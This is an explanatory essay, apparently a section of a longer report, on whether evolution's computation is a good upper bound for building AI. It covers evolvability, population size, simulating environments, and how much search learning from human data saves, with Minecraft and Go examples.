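Mutations happen regardless of what an animal needs, but their effects depend on how its genome is organised and how its body develops, both of which also evolved. If changes in these made random mutations useful more often, later evolution was a better search than earlier evolution. Comparing engineered search with blind trial and error would then overstate how much computation engineers can save.

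Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. It differs from a high mutation rate, because most extra mutations do nothing or do harm. Suppose two species are equally numerous and mutate equally often, but one mutation in 10,000 is useful in the first and one in 1,000 is useful in the second. The second species gets useful mutations ten times as often.

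### A code that softens errors

Cells build a protein by reading a gene three letters at a time. Each triplet, or codon, either specifies one of 20 amino acids to add to the protein or marks the protein's end. There are 64 codons, so most amino acids have several. Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin note in *Evolution of the genetic code* (2007) that 69 per cent of changes to a codon's third letter leave the amino acid the same. Many other changes substitute a chemically similar one, so the protein may still work.

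Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, tested how unusual this arrangement is. They kept the codons in their existing groups and shuffled the 20 amino acids among the groups to make a million alternative codes. For each code, they went through every possible single-letter change, squared the resulting change in a chemical property related to how amino acids interact with water, and took the average. With all errors treated as equally likely, 114 of the million codes had a lower average than the real one. When Freeland and Hurst gave more weight to the mistakes cells make most often in reading genes, only one did. They warned that the data on those mistakes were limited.

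"One in a million" measures how rare such a code is, not how much it helps. The real code's average error was 2.63, compared with 7.63 for the random codes, so it reduces the damage by about two-thirds on this measure. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle 20 amino acids, so even at one in a million there would be roughly two trillion better codes.

The code looks less exceptional by other standards. Rozhoňová, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability*, considered several chemical properties at once and found that 5.48 per cent of shuffled codes were at least as robust as the real one. Novozhilov and colleagues concluded that the real code is only about halfway up a fitness peak of moderate height. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, place it near an optimum, but their measure also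 includes how well the code matches the amounts of each amino acid that organisms use.

A genetic code that tolerates errors could in principle slow evolution, since a mutation that changes little can't improve much. Rozhoňová and colleagues tested this using laboratory measurements of how changes at a few positions affect four proteins. More robust codes tended to give smoother fitness landscapes, with fewer peaks where a population could get stuck, though the relationship was weak. For one protein, the real code gave 115 peaks, compared with a median of 231 for the shuffled codes. In three of the six data sets, however, the real code did not stand out from the shuffled codes.

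The most direct test so far found no benefit. Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026), in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory*, built ten alternative genetic codes in test tubes and used them to make proteins from randomly mutated genes. The mutations did about as much harm under every code. But the ten codes differed only moderately in predicted harm, covering 18 per cent of the range found among random codes for the amino acid property that Freeland and Hurst used.

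Nearly all life shares the genetic code, so the code is far older than the first neuron. The evolution anchor therefore includes none of the computation needed to find the code, although every animal it counts benefited from it.

### Separating good mutations from bad

Recombination, the reshuffling of two parents' genes in their offspring, is also older than nervous systems. Suppose a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent arises in an animal with two harmful mutations that each lower it by 1 per cent. Without recombination, the animal's descendants inherit all three and are worse off than animals with none, so the good mutation tends to die out. With recombination, if the animal mates with one that has none of the three and the genes are on different chromosomes, a quarter of the young that inherit the good mutation inherit neither of the harmful ones.

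A good mutation with a 3 per cent advantage would outweigh the two bad ones, so it could spread without recombination, but it would carry both of them through the population. CSHL Press' *Evolution of Genetic Systems* gives this as one way harmful mutations build up in populations without sex.

Recombination also combines good mutations that arose in different animals, as in MacKay's model. Without it, two families with different improvements compete until one displaces the other, and the losing family's improvement has to arise again. But recombination can break up sets of mutations that work only together, as can happen when a population crosses a fitness valley.

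Engineers who simulate evolution don't get these benefits automatically. CSHL Press points out that splicing two working programs together is disastrous in most computer languages, so evolutionary algorithms need languages designed so that spliced programs can still work. Two animals of the same species, by contrast, can combine their genes in offspring because their genomes have nearly the same layout and the offspring's development tolerates the mixture.

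### Parts that can change separately

A network is modular if it consists of clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. This makes a mutation in one cluster less likely to disturb the others. Animals are modular in many respects, with separate organs, limbs and senses, but simulated evolution usually produces designs that are not modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* attributes this to the number of possible changes that connect one module to another, which is so large that at least one of them nearly always raises fitness.

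In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved modular designs by repeatedly changing the goal. Their simulated logic circuits switched between reporting whether two pairs of inputs both contained a mismatch and reporting whether at least one did. The sub-problems stayed the same and only their combination changed. As *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* describes, networks evolved under such goals had a module for each sub-problem, and evolution quickly rewired the links between modules when the goal changed. With a constant goal, even networks that started out modular lost that structure.

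It isn't clear how often natural environments change in this way. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) raised this doubt in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* and tried a simpler explanation for modularity. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, so selection should favour animals with fewer and shorter ones, whether or not modularity helps later evolution.

In one experiment, researchers evolved small networks to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained certain patterns. One treatment selected only for accuracy. The other also selected for shorter total connection length, but in only a quarter of selection decisions. After 25,000 generations on the same task, the networks also selected for shorter connections had a median modularity score of 0.42, against 0.18 for the others, and were slightly more accurate.

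The researchers then took networks that had mastered the task and changed the task from "both halves" to "either half". Networks with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those without one. For the reverse change, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

A simple penalty made evolution about twenty times faster at adapting to the new task. But the researchers had chosen a problem that divides neatly into two halves, and the new task used the same halves. A brain that faces a new kind of problem may gain much less from its existing modules.

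### Growing a body from reusable parts

Regulatory genes switch other genes on and off as an animal grows, and the same genes help build many parts of its body. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions that altering particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. This doesn't help the fly, but it shows that a small genetic change can produce a whole structure that evolved long ago.

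More modest changes can be useful. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives the example of limb length. If each limb's length varied independently, a taller animal would need several mutations, and an animal with only one long leg would be worse off. If one gene affects all the limbs, a single mutation gives a taller animal that can still walk. Its muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit the longer bones without further mutations. Similarly, if a mutation enlarges part of the brain, the extra neurons can form connections as they grow and as the animal learns.

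The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call this facilitated variation. It could save a great deal of search, because the need for coordinated changes creates fitness valleys. In the earlier example, an improvement took a million times longer to arise because its first step was harmful. Development that makes both changes at once removes that delay. Nobody knows how often this happened during the evolution of the human brain. Development also locks designs in, as the laryngeal nerve illustrates.

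The computer scientist Eric Baum argued more broadly in *What Is Thought?* (2004) that the genome is a compact program whose organisation is itself a valuable product of evolution, because small random edits to it often produce meaningful changes. Changing a random character in an ordinary computer program usually breaks it, while changing a well-chosen setting gives a different program that still runs. In Baum's view, much of evolution's work was finding good settings. If so, an engineer who evolves a network from scratch can't assume that its mutations will be useful as often as an animal's.

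### Bacteria that evolved a switch

Most of this evidence comes from finished genomes or simulations, but Barnett, Meister and Rainey watched living bacteria become more evolvable (*Experimental evolution of evolvability*, *Science*, 2025). One type of the bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid it grows in, while another type makes no cellulose. Each type's growth creates conditions that favour the other.

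The team started four populations, each with eight lineages, and required every lineage to evolve repeatedly from one type to the other and back. A lineage had six days to lose the mat and three to regain it, each time through new mutations. The researchers replaced any lineage that failed with a copy of a surviving one. Selection therefore acted on lineages for their ability to evolve, as well as on cells for how well they grew.

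During the three-year experiment, one population evolved a genetic switch. At first its lineages changed type through mutations in many genes, but the changes increasingly came from one regulatory gene, and often from the same seven letters within it. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven letters garbles the rest of the gene and turns it off. Deleting the copy turns the gene back on. Each extra copy also makes further changes more likely, because the cell's copying machinery is more likely to slip on repeated sequences.

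The mutation rate at that spot rose about 10,000-fold but did not rise across the genome as a whole. The share of lineages that died out at each change of type fell from 26 to 10 per cent. Two other populations instead lost part of their DNA repair, which raised mutation rates throughout the genome at least 300-fold, and the fourth died out.

The switch was useful only because the same two conditions kept returning. It makes old solutions quick to find again, which is different from finding new ones. Barnett and colleagues call their strict selection on lineages contrived, but they note that disease-causing bacteria face similar selection from the immune system and have many such switches. Animals with long generations and slowly changing surroundings probably have far fewer chances to evolve such a switch.

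### Evolution as learning

Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolvability can evolve without foresight, even though its benefits come later, because learning systems also work without foresight. A network trained on photographs of dogs can recognise a new dog because the new photograph resembles the old ones. In the same way, past environments could shape development so that mutations tend to produce bodies suited to similar new environments. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, gives the example of a nervous system that recognises snakes in general rather than only the outline of a rattlesnake.

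Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested the parallel between evolution and learning on simulated gene networks that grew into insect-like bodies. They defined a family of eight bodies that combined the same features, such as wings and antennae, in different ways, but selected for only three, switching from one to another. They then gave the evolved networks random starting conditions and recorded which bodies grew.

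Some networks had in effect memorised the three bodies. Machine-learning engineers call this overfitting, and their standard remedies include adding noise to the training data and penalising connections. The biological equivalents are a noisy environment and a cost on interactions between genes. As predicted, adding these made the networks tend to produce other members of the family, which selection had never favoured.

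*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) distinguishes "smarter" variability from more mutations. But the model environments were built from recurring parts, and the parallel between evolution and learning doesn't imply that evolution learns as quickly as a trained network. Selection still gains at most a few bits of information from each lifetime, though better development turns those bits into more improvement.

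### Selected for, or a by-product?

Biologists disagree about whether natural selection favours evolvability for its own sake. In 2007 the population geneticist Michael Lynch argued that there was little evidence that it does, and that much of the complexity of genomes could have arisen without being selected for. The difficulty is that a gene that will help an animal's distant descendants adapt gives the animal itself no advantage, so the gene can disappear by chance long before it becomes useful. The problem is worse in small populations, where chance easily outweighs weak selection.

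Much of what looks like foresight in evolution could be a by-product of other processes. The modules in Clune's networks evolved because selection favoured fewer connections. The genetic code's tolerance of errors may also be a by-product, if related amino acids took over neighbouring codons as the code expanded, although Novozhilov and colleagues say this doesn't account for all of it.

The *Pseudomonas* experiment showed, though, that selection can act on evolvability in some conditions. The mutations that led to the bacteria's switch also had immediate benefits, which kept them from disappearing before the switch was complete. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reports that in Lenski's *E. coli*, the strains that eventually won were those with the most potential for further adaptation. Even so, Wagner (2022) found little experimental evidence that evolvability is itself an adaptation, and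 the *Pseudomonas* experiment adds only one result to that evidence.

Whether evolvability can arise as a by-product or must be selected for directly matters to engineers because direct selection takes far more computation. Getting it as a by-product may require only a different objective, such as one with a small penalty on network connections. Selecting for it directly means testing how well a variant's descendants adapt, so evaluating one variant requires evaluating many others. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) describes an algorithm that favours individuals whose offspring are both diverse and successful, which it can judge only by testing offspring.

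### Subtracting evolution's improvements from the discount

The anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP already reflects whatever improvements evolution made to its own search. If useful mutations had been rarer, evolution would have needed more lifetimes to reach the human brain by the same route. A simulated evolution that lacks those improvements would also need more lifetimes, which would offset some of the computation an engineer could save in other ways. Suppose better settings reduce the number of simulated lifetimes needed by a factor of 10,000, but the simulated genomes are so crude that useful mutations are 1,000 times rarer. The net reduction is then only a factor of 10.

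Engineers can avoid some of this loss by using gradient descent, which needs neither sex to separate good changes from bad nor development that keeps every intermediate body alive. For choices without a gradient, such as a neural network's design, engineers can divide the system into modules themselves or have a language model propose changes.

Other mechanisms are easy to copy now that biologists have described them. An engineer can add recombination or a connection cost to a simulation without repeating the search that produced it, although the simulated genomes must be able to survive recombination. Animal development is much harder to copy, because nobody knows how to write a genome whose random mutations are useful as often as an animal's. If much of the way development is organised evolved after the first neurons appeared, part of the 10⁴¹ FLOP went into producing it, and engineers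 who can neither copy nor replace it will have to repeat that part of the search.

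## What did evolution have for free that engineers must pay for?

Evolution had advantages outside the genome, including an enormous number of organisms alive at the same time and a world for them to live in. An engineer who reruns evolution on a computer has to use computation to simulate every animal and whatever it sees, eats and runs away from. Both requirements could reduce the efficiency advantage of engineered search over natural selection.

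Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) and 10¹⁹ insects alive today. Natural selection acts on all of them at once. A computer that tested a million insects per second would take about 300,000 years to test one generation. But the size of this advantage depends on how much the extra organisms contributed, which was often very little.

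### A billion times more organisms, 2.6 times the speed

In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Desai and Fisher calculated how fast an asexual population adapts when many useful mutations are possible. In their basic model, N is the population size, U is an individual's chance of getting a useful mutation in one generation, and every useful mutation raises fitness by the same amount, s.

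In a small population, useful mutations spread one at a time. A population of N individuals, each with a probability U of gaining a useful mutation, produces about N × U of them per generation. Each mutation has a probability of about s of not dying out by chance, and each one that survives adds s to fitness. Average fitness therefore rises by about N × U × s² per generation, so doubling the population doubles the rate of improvement.

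In a large population, new useful mutations appear while earlier ones are still spreading. Without sex, lines that carry different mutations can't combine, so they compete, and most of them lose. A useful mutation in an average individual is nearly always wasted, because the fittest individuals are already several mutations ahead. Only mutations among these few leaders last, and a bigger population has hardly any more leaders. It helps only indirectly. A leading type takes longer to take over a bigger population, so the leaders get further ahead of the average and multiply faster. The speed, v, is then roughly

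v ≈ s² × (2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)) / (ln(s/U))²

If each useful mutation raises fitness by 1 per cent (s = 0.01) and one individual in 100,000 gets one per generation (U = 10⁻⁵), then ln(s/U) is 6.9. For a billion organisms, ln(Ns) is 16.1, and v is 0.0001 × (32.2 − 6.9)/47.7, or about 0.000053. For 10¹⁸ organisms, ln(Ns) is 36.8 and v is 0.00014, so a population a billion times larger adapts only 2.6 times as fast.

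| Population | Generations per useful mutation gained | Lives per useful mutation gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10⁷ |
| 10⁹ | 190 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁸ | 70 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

(The first row uses the formula for small populations.) Someone who has to supply the resources for every life would choose the population of 1,000, because it needs about seven trillion times fewer lives than the largest population, though about 140 times as many generations.

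One can't simply take those thirteen orders of magnitude off the anchor, though. The model leaves out harmful mutations, which small populations are worse at removing. Cotra's 10²¹ animals also belonged to many species, so they were never one population, and many of them reproduced sexually.

Sex speeds up adaptation but doesn't necessarily remove the diminishing returns from larger populations. *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (2011) finds that when recombination is only moderately frequent, the speed again changes from growing in proportion to the population to growing with its logarithm. In that range, doubling the recombination rate makes adaptation about four times as fast, while doubling the population has little effect. The benefit of sex also depends on how much there is to recombine. In *Rate of adaptation in sexuals and asexuals* (2013), the model genome has only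 two places where useful mutations can occur, and sex at most about doubles the speed, even in extremely large populations.

According to *Statistical Physics of Biological Evolution* (2012), experiments with bacteria have shown, at least qualitatively, that competition between mutations slows adaptation. It can also hold back one part of an organism while other parts improve. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes an experiment with 60 populations of *E. coli*, founded from six strains with different versions of the machinery that builds proteins. After 1,000 generations, 59 populations were significantly fitter, but competition from useful mutations elsewhere in the genome had slowed improvements to that machinery. In the same way, competition from more beneficial mutations in a species' immune system would slow small improvements to its brain.

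### When numbers do count

The calculation changes if the improvement is rare. If it arises only once in 10²⁰ births, a population of 10⁹ will wait about 10¹¹ generations for it to appear, and a population of 10¹⁸ about 100. In Desai and Fisher's model, diminishing returns set in when N × U reaches about 1/ln(Ns). With a billion organisms and an advantage of 1 per cent, this happens when improvements arise more often than about once in 16 billion births. For much rarer improvements, the speed of evolution is proportional to the population, as it was in the formulas for crossing a fitness valley. Simulating a thousandth as many animals then takes a thousand times as many generations, so it saves no computation.

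Large populations don't reliably find the rare routes either. *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* reports simulations in which even large populations very rarely escaped local fitness peaks, although it predicts that much larger ones would escape more easily.

Cotra thought natural populations were probably far too large to be computationally efficient. That seems right for the steady accumulation of common improvements, but wrong for any step that depended on a very unlikely mutation. Nobody knows how many such steps there were on the way to the human brain. Shulman and Bostrom mention that nervous systems evolved only once, so the first neuron may have been one such step. But an engineer wouldn't need to repeat it, because biologists can already describe what a neuron does.

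The saving from smaller populations also depends on which animals the engineer simulates, and it is small if the engineer replaces worms with something like people. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* estimates that a thousand generations of 10,000 individuals would take 10³¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP, and that a million generations of a billion individuals would take 10³⁹ to 10⁴³. The larger run has only 10¹⁵ lifetimes, compared with 10³¹ in the earlier breakdown of the anchor, but it takes about as much computation as the anchor because each lifetime takes at least 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as thirty years of a human brain. The average animal in the anchor used 10¹⁰.

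Earth may be one of the few planets where intelligence evolved, in which case evolution also had the benefit of many attempts on other planets. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, who used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which an expanding civilisation typically arises on about one planet in 10²⁰. Erdil nevertheless concluded that luck probably adds no more than six orders of magnitude to the anchor, reasoning that many separate searches achieve much less than one longer search.

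For example, suppose a planet must complete six very unlikely steps in order. Ten times as many planets make it ten times as likely that one of them will succeed. Ten times as long on a single planet can make success a million times as likely, because each of the six steps gets ten times as long. Planets can't pass the steps they have completed to one another, and neither can separate species.

### What would it take to simulate a world?

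The anchor includes what neurons do but not what they respond to. When a hawk dives at a vole, nobody has to calculate how air flows over its wings, how its body turns nerve signals into movement and tires, or which way the vole will run. Voles that hide well leave more young, so catching them gets harder without anyone redesigning the test. Weather, parasites and the grass the vole eats also affect the outcome.

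In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere objects that working out what a neuron does requires knowing what stimulates it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could not have been trained by running its network alone, because the network needed a Go board to respond to. Rerunning evolution would similarly require a simulated world. Sempere doesn't know how much computation that would add, but he thinks it could be many orders of magnitude.

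Jennifer Lin raised a similar objection in 2022. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, an engineer would need a complex environment, bodies that connect simulated brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Lin didn't expect the environment to be a technical obstacle, given the state of virtual reality, but she thought it could take a significant share of the total computation. *A review of the bio anchors report* emphasises the range of designs. Nobody knows how to specify a range that includes a good enough design and is small enough to search, and adding computation to the anchor wouldn't solve that problem.

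The published estimates differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt worked out the two lowest from examples that Sempere gave.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | A home computer able to run the video game keeps running for a billion years | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| One atmosphere | A supercomputer used to simulate the atmosphere runs at full capacity for a billion years | 4 × 10²⁹ |
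| Erdil's energy budget | A small part of the energy that reaches Earth goes into computation | 10⁴⁵ |
| Every atom | Each atom takes 1 FLOP per second | 10⁶⁰ |

The two lowest figures add almost nothing to 10⁴¹. The atmosphere figure is higher than it needs to be, because the supercomputer simulates a day of weather in 25 minutes. At about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per simulated day, simulating the whole period would take only about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But simulations of the whole atmosphere typically use blocks of air kilometres wide, which are far too coarse to simulate a hawk hunting a vole.

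Both figures also assume that all the animals can share one small simulation. A separate Minecraft world for each of Cotra's 10²¹ animals would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times the anchor. Allocating computation by area instead would take far less. Cotra's animals together perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so doubling the anchor would provide one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres of the planet. That might be enough for hawks and voles, but on Cotra's numbers the same area would contain 50 million worms.

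Erdil derived his figure from the energy Earth receives from the sun and radiates back into space, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 3 kelvin, this would allow 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. He then greatly reduced this number because one FLOP probably takes hundreds of erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the theoretical limit, most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, and Earth's surface is at 300 kelvin. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

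This limits how much computation could have taken place on Earth, but it doesn't limit how much computation a simulation of Earth would need. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. They also replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or body, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly less than Cotra's figure.

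*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for counting atoms because neurons have no special role in natural selection. During an animal's life, activity in its brain can improve that brain. Natural selection changes DNA, and a weak heart or a drought affects which animals pass on their DNA just as a brain does. The estimate assumes 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment, and allows 10¹⁶ seconds. (The post gives the total as 10⁷⁰, but its own numbers multiply to 10⁶⁰.)

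Even this is too low for a real molecular simulation, which usually advances about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds at a time and so would need at least 10⁷⁵ FLOP. But producing intelligence may not require anywhere near this much. The hawk would see the same vole in a much simpler simulation as in one that tracks every atom in the vole's liver.

The effect on the discount depends on how much computation simulating the world takes compared with the brains. If it takes the same amount, the engineer's total doubles, a rise of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If it takes ten times as much, the total rises by about one order of magnitude. The anchor already includes part of the environment, because animals are each other's predators, prey and mates, and Cotra counted all their neurons.

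### Cheaper worlds

Shulman and Bostrom suggested designing an environment to select for intelligence, but they doubt that it should imitate nature as closely as possible. They point out that AI programs often learn in very abstract worlds, such as mathematics or simple games. Applying the rules of Go takes almost no computation, and a program can play against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Cotra thought that video games and the agents that play them took roughly similar amounts of computation, and saw no reason why the games' computation should grow faster than the agents'.

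Simple ecosystems can also take little computing power to simulate. *Biomaker CA* (Randazzo and Mordvintsev, 2023) describes two-dimensional grid worlds that run on GPUs. Seeds have to grow into plant-like organisms, survive where nutrients are scarce, and reproduce with variation, and the physics can be changed from one world to another. But competing for nutrients is far simpler than reasoning, and nobody has yet evolved human-level intelligence in an artificial ecosystem. Abstract worlds have a related weakness, since a program can become superhuman at Go without learning anything about physical objects or animals. It isn't clear how many such worlds an engineer would have to combine, or how varied they would have to be.

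Training on text avoids most of the computation needed to simulate the real world, because people have already recorded a great deal about it. But text can't respond to what a model does. A child can drop a cup from different heights and see when it breaks, while a model trained on text about cups can't choose the next experiment. Using a model in the real world can provide some of this feedback without simulation, such as when a program it wrote crashes or its advice turns out to be wrong.

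Engineers can therefore still use the real world for free, but testing there can be slow. Shulman and Bostrom considered giving simulated creatures robot bodies and concluded that repeating important evolutionary developments this way might take millions of years. Software is much faster to test, and many copies of a model can work at once, but if a model advises farmers, the results of its advice still won't be known until the harvest.

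Learned world models could avoid some of that waiting. These networks are trained on recordings to predict what will happen next, including after a particular action, so an agent can practise inside the predictions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates scenes that a person can explore in real time and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. The following month, researchers reported that an agent called Dreamer 4 had learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task with many steps, by practising in a model trained on recorded play rather than in the game itself.

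A learned model can save computation by leaving out detail, since predicting that a cup will break doesn't require tracking its atoms. But generating video with a large network can easily take more computation than running a game like Minecraft directly, so learned models are most useful where no efficient simulator exists. They are least reliable in situations missing from the recordings they were trained on, and an agent may learn to exploit their mistakes. In nature, an animal that tried something no animal had done before still faced the real consequences.

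## How much search does learning from human-produced data avoid?

Text gives engineers a substitute for a simulated world, and it also records what people have learned through search. People have spent thousands of years trying out ideas, tools and arguments, and their writing includes many of the ones that worked. A language model learns from that writing by imitation during pretraining, usually its longest stage of training. It predicts each next token of human-written text, and every wrong prediction yields a correction. The alternative is reinforcement learning, the engineer's form of trial and error, in which a model attempts a task and a program rewards it for succeeding.

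### What an example provides and what an attempt provides

Suppose an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has to continue "The sky is", and gives "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000. Seeing the right word provides log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. If the model had to guess, and learned only whether its guess was right, it would nearly always find out that one more word was wrong. With a probability p of being right, a guess provides on average

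−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Here that is 0.00018, about 90,000 times less than the example provides. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who uses this illustration, points out that the difference disappears when the model is right half the time, since an example and a guess then provide one bit each. But he argues that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about as much computation as the last, so a model that learned only by guessing would spend most of its training where guesses provide almost nothing.

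Real tasks also take more than one word. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A model that reasons through a hard mathematics problem may write over 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether the answer is right. That result provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. The essay's guess for a long software task is a million tokens. On these figures, imitation provides 30,000 times as much information per token as trial and error on the mathematics problem, and 3 million times as much on the software task.

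These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and models don't retain everything in their training data. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his 2025 interview with an early OpenAI researcher, Patel calculates that one version of Meta's Llama 3 has room to store only about 0.07 bits per token of its training text. Using that figure instead of 3 bits would reduce the ratio from 30,000 to 700. *SRPO* (2026), which describes a training method that scores every token, reports a smaller advantage in practice, with such methods needing 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps to match the performance of training on a single reward per attempt. These methods start from models already trained on a great deal of text, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much trial and error a model would need without that training.

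Some bits of information are also more useful for training than others. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) observes that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten steps, which pretraining never does. He thinks this is because a reward depends only on success at the task, while most of what a model learns by predicting text is unrelated to any particular task. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers gives a signal at every token, but works less well than rewarding those answers.

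An experiment on arithmetic word problems supports him. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained model that solved 76 per cent of the problems and trained only 13 parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91 per cent, while imitating written solutions raised it to 83 per cent. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. A model that imitates a solution has to learn its incidental wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts, and when only some succeed, features that don't affect success tend to cancel out.

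So a few bits can be enough when a model is already close to succeeding, but Beren agrees that so few couldn't teach it a language from scratch.

### Whose search was it?

People learned that death cap mushrooms are poisonous because some of those who ate them died. A model can learn the same fact from a few sentences, without testing any mushrooms. This is borrowed search, meaning the results of an earlier search that a later one reuses without repeating that search.

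A very rough calculation gives an idea of how much thinking lies behind human knowledge. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If each lived for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), and a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as Cotra estimated, then

10¹¹ people × 10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 10³⁵ FLOP.

This arithmetic is illustrative, and its result is much too high as an estimate of the computation that went into text. Brains use a lot of their computation for seeing, walking and sleeping. Most people left no writing, and many solved problems that others had already solved.

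Another estimate counts only the time spent writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At one token per second, people would need about 470,000 years to write that much text, and their brains would perform 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in that time. This is probably too low, because a proof that takes an hour to write down may have taken years to find. The two estimates differ by nearly seven orders of magnitude, and the true figure could be almost anywhere between them.

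Neither includes the evolution of the brains that did the thinking, which Cotra estimates took a million times more computation than all human thought. It isn't obvious that a model trained on text benefits from any of that computation. Brains produced the text, but the text doesn't contain their design. Gradient descent still has to find some mechanism inside the network that can produce similar text, and that mechanism may have little in common with a brain.

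Karpathy nevertheless calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because he thinks it does much of what evolution did for animals. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. Engineers don't know how to rerun the evolution that built in this ability, but training a system to imitate internet documents also builds in a lot that reinforcement learning can start from.

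Patel objected that because the genome's size is limited, evolution gave animals a way to acquire knowledge more than knowledge itself, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy replied that pretraining provides both. A model trained to continue text also learns to pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep that ability, because he suspects models rely too heavily on what they remember.

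An estimate of when engineers will match human intelligence should include the search saved by learning from human-produced data, since the text exists and anyone can train on it. But this saving should be left out when the question is whether gradient descent is a better search method than natural selection, which had no such data. In either case, it can't be multiplied by the whole saving from gradients, because the two overlap. Gradient descent works so well on language partly because text provides a correction at every word.

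### Minecraft with and without human players

The most direct way to measure the saving is to train the same system with and without human examples. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) with Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools. Videos of people playing are plentiful, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. The team paid people to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements, and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer the players' actions from the video. This network then labelled 70,000 hours of internet video with actions, and a second network learned from the labelled video to imitate the players.

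The team tested how much this helped by giving agents ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Agents received a reward for each item they obtained along the way.

| Training before reinforcement learning | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| None | Almost no reward; never reliably collected wood |
| Imitation of general play | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but couldn't smelt iron |
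| Imitation of general play, then of early-game play | Made iron pickaxes in over 80 per cent of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent |

People given the same task made iron pickaxes in 57 per cent of games and diamond pickaxes in 12 per cent.

Reinforcement learning ran for about 1.3 million games, or 25 years of play. The videos add up to only eight years, but without them the agent made almost no progress. To collect one log, an agent already facing a tree has to press the attack button 60 times in a row. If it presses the button at random half the time, the chance of 60 presses in a row is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

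That number reflects the controls as much as the task. An agent that pressed the button 90 per cent of the time would succeed about once in 550 tries. Baker and colleagues note that earlier programs with simplified controls had found diamonds in about 0.1 per cent of games. In 2023 the program DreamerV3 learned to find them without any human examples, again with simpler controls than a keyboard and mouse. The experiment shows that imitation can determine whether an agent learns a task at all, but because the agent without imitation failed, we can't calculate the ratio of search needed with and without it.

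### Go, where imitation saved less than a day

Go allows a comparison between learning with and without human data. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating 100,000 games between strong amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started with random moves and played only against itself. A network of the same design, trained to imitate human games, played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

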